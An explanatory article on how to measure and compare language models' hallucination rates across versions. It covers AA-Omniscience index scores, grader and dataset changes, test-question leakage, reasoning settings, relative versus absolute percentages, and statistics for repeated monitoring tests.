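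In August 2026 OpenAI updated Sol for ChatGPT. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the updated version made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three prompt sets. Luna, a smaller model, made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. Sol's 60% reduction is compatible with the "slightly fewer" errors reported in July, because the July comparison was with the full GPT-5.5 rather than the faster Instant model.

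OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations. The largest improvements are at very low reasoning settings, so someone who already used Sol at high effort should expect less of a difference. Almost every comparison between versions shows an improvement, which is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's models have become more accurate. But OpenAI chose the prompts and the grader each time, and the reductions can't be multiplied into one overall figure because the tests and baselines changed between comparisons.

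### The same test over a year

AA-Omniscience is an outside check that also covers Anthropic's and Google's models. When it launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported a top index of 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33, according to an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's results page. By September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. On the revised test that followed in October, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48.

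Ratios between index scores have no meaning, because zero on this scale only means that right and wrong answers balance. The rise from 4.8 to 44 between November and September therefore doesn't show that models became nine times as reliable. The index also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, even if it fabricates just as much. The next table separates changes in accuracy from changes in fabrication, using the published accuracies, indexes and hallucination rates.

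| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
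| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

The index rose by 38 points from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1. About 31 of those points came from more correct answers and only seven from fewer wrong ones. When Fable 5.1 doesn't answer correctly, it is more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer rather than decline. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but gave far fewer wrong answers. That kind of improvement is more relevant than the index to a buyer worried about fabrication.

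Tracking the best score over time can also mislead, because different kinds of models may achieve it on different dates. The lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis in spring 2026 was 17%, for Grok 4.20. The lowest rate was 1% in September and 4% after the October revision. The 1% score came from MiniCPM5-1B, the small model that declined nearly every question, so the drop did not mean that hallucination had almost disappeared across models.

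### When the questions or the grader change

Gemini 4 Carbon's index of 54 can't be compared directly with Astra's 44 because it comes from a different set of questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both sets. It scored 43 on the original, one point behind Astra, and 46 on the revised one, eight points behind Carbon. That suggests that Carbon leads Astra by about seven points, not ten. But a single model is weak evidence of how scores on the two sets compare. Fable 5.1 gained three points from the change, while Artificial Analysis says that most models lost points, so Astra might have lost points too. A tester who replaces a dataset should run a dozen or more models on both sets and publish the results. The same applies to Vectara's leaderboard, which switched to a new set of articles in late 2025.

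The model that grades AA-Omniscience answers has also changed. According to Artificial Analysis's version history, Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash after the older model went out of service, and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview in August 2026. Artificial Analysis updated all its published results when it made the August change, so it is safer to take an old model's score from the current page than from an old article.

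The hallucination rate made up only 4% of the company's composite index at the time, so a model's rate could have changed by almost 25 percentage points while the composite moved by less than one point. Testers should save every answer so they can give old and new answers to the same grader even after a developer withdraws the old model.

OpenAI warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. In May 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.827 for avoiding hateful content. In August, it gave the same model 1.000 and the model's June update 0.965. The August scores show a small decline from the original to the update, but comparing the May score with the update's score would suggest a large improvement. Although these scores don't measure hallucination, the same problem can affect any series of published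 rates.

Published figures can also be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had configured the earlier run incorrectly. A reader who relies on a figure should check whether the developer has since revised it.

### Leaked questions

If test questions appear in a new model's training text, the model can learn the answers, and its hallucination rate will fall on the test but not elsewhere. A tester can look for this by keeping some questions private and comparing each version's results on the public and private questions. Suppose the old version fails on 20% of both sets, and the new one fails on 8% of the public questions and 17% of the private ones. The three-point fall on private questions is the better estimate of the improvement. The other nine points of the fall on public questions probably come from the model having learned the answers.

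Artificial Analysis reports that on the revised AA-Omniscience, the average score on the public questions was only 0.2 points below the average on the private ones. The company made this comparison at launch, before models could have trained on the newly published questions, so it doesn't yet show much about leaks. It does provide a baseline, and if future models do clearly better on the public questions, that would suggest a leak.

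### Different settings under similar names

Search access can change a model's fabrication rate more than a new version does, as it did for biographies in OpenAI's tests of long answers. A developer who tested the old version without search and the new one with it could report a large improvement even if the underlying model were the same.

Reasoning effort also affects results, but more effort does not always improve them. In September, Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an index of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. Artificial Analysis normally runs models that reason before answering at a temperature of 0.6 and other models at zero, so comparing an old model of one kind with a new model of the other changes both reasoning and temperature. OpenAI chose the lowest reasoning setting for its August figures because most people use it, so the figures are a poor guide for someone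 who always picks the highest setting.

A product name doesn't identify the version either. After the August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to one model in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Two people could test "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same day and get different results without either making a mistake. Where a developer offers fixed, dated versions, testers should use them and report the exact identifier.

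### Percentages of what?

A 60% reduction in errors could mean a fall from 30% to 12%, which is 18 fewer bad answers in every hundred, or from 2% to 0.8%, which is about one fewer. Relative increases can also mislead. In its simulation of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that forbidden sexual content rose by 40% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that was a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, or two more in every 10,000. A report should give both rates, the difference in percentage points and its confidence interval. It can then add the relative change, labelled as applying to either claims or responses.

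### How long a measured rate lasts

A fabrication rate measured on a fixed model version remains valid for that version as long as users keep asking the same mix of questions and the true answers don't change, but a rate measured on a public chatbot may be out of date within weeks because the company can update the model. OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.5 Instant on 4 May 2026, updated the model later that month and again in June, and announced its replacement on 6 August. A study of ChatGPT's everyday model in early May would have tested a version that most users no longer had three months later.

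An organisation that depends on a chatbot should repeat its test after every announced update and also on a schedule, since companies don't always announce changes. Suppose it keeps a private set of 500 prompts, and two runs of the same version give different results on 30 of them, about 15 in each direction. A month later, the chatbot fails 24 prompts it had passed and passes 8 it had failed. The paired test gives z = 16/√32, or 2.8, which is good evidence that something has changed.

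Even if the hallucination rate never changed, twelve monthly tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing at the 1% level lowers that to about 11%, and the result in this example would still be significant. With a set of 500 prompts, a shift of one percentage point in the hallucination rate would usually go unnoticed, because the results for about 30 prompts change by chance. The organisation needs a larger set if a shift that small would matter.
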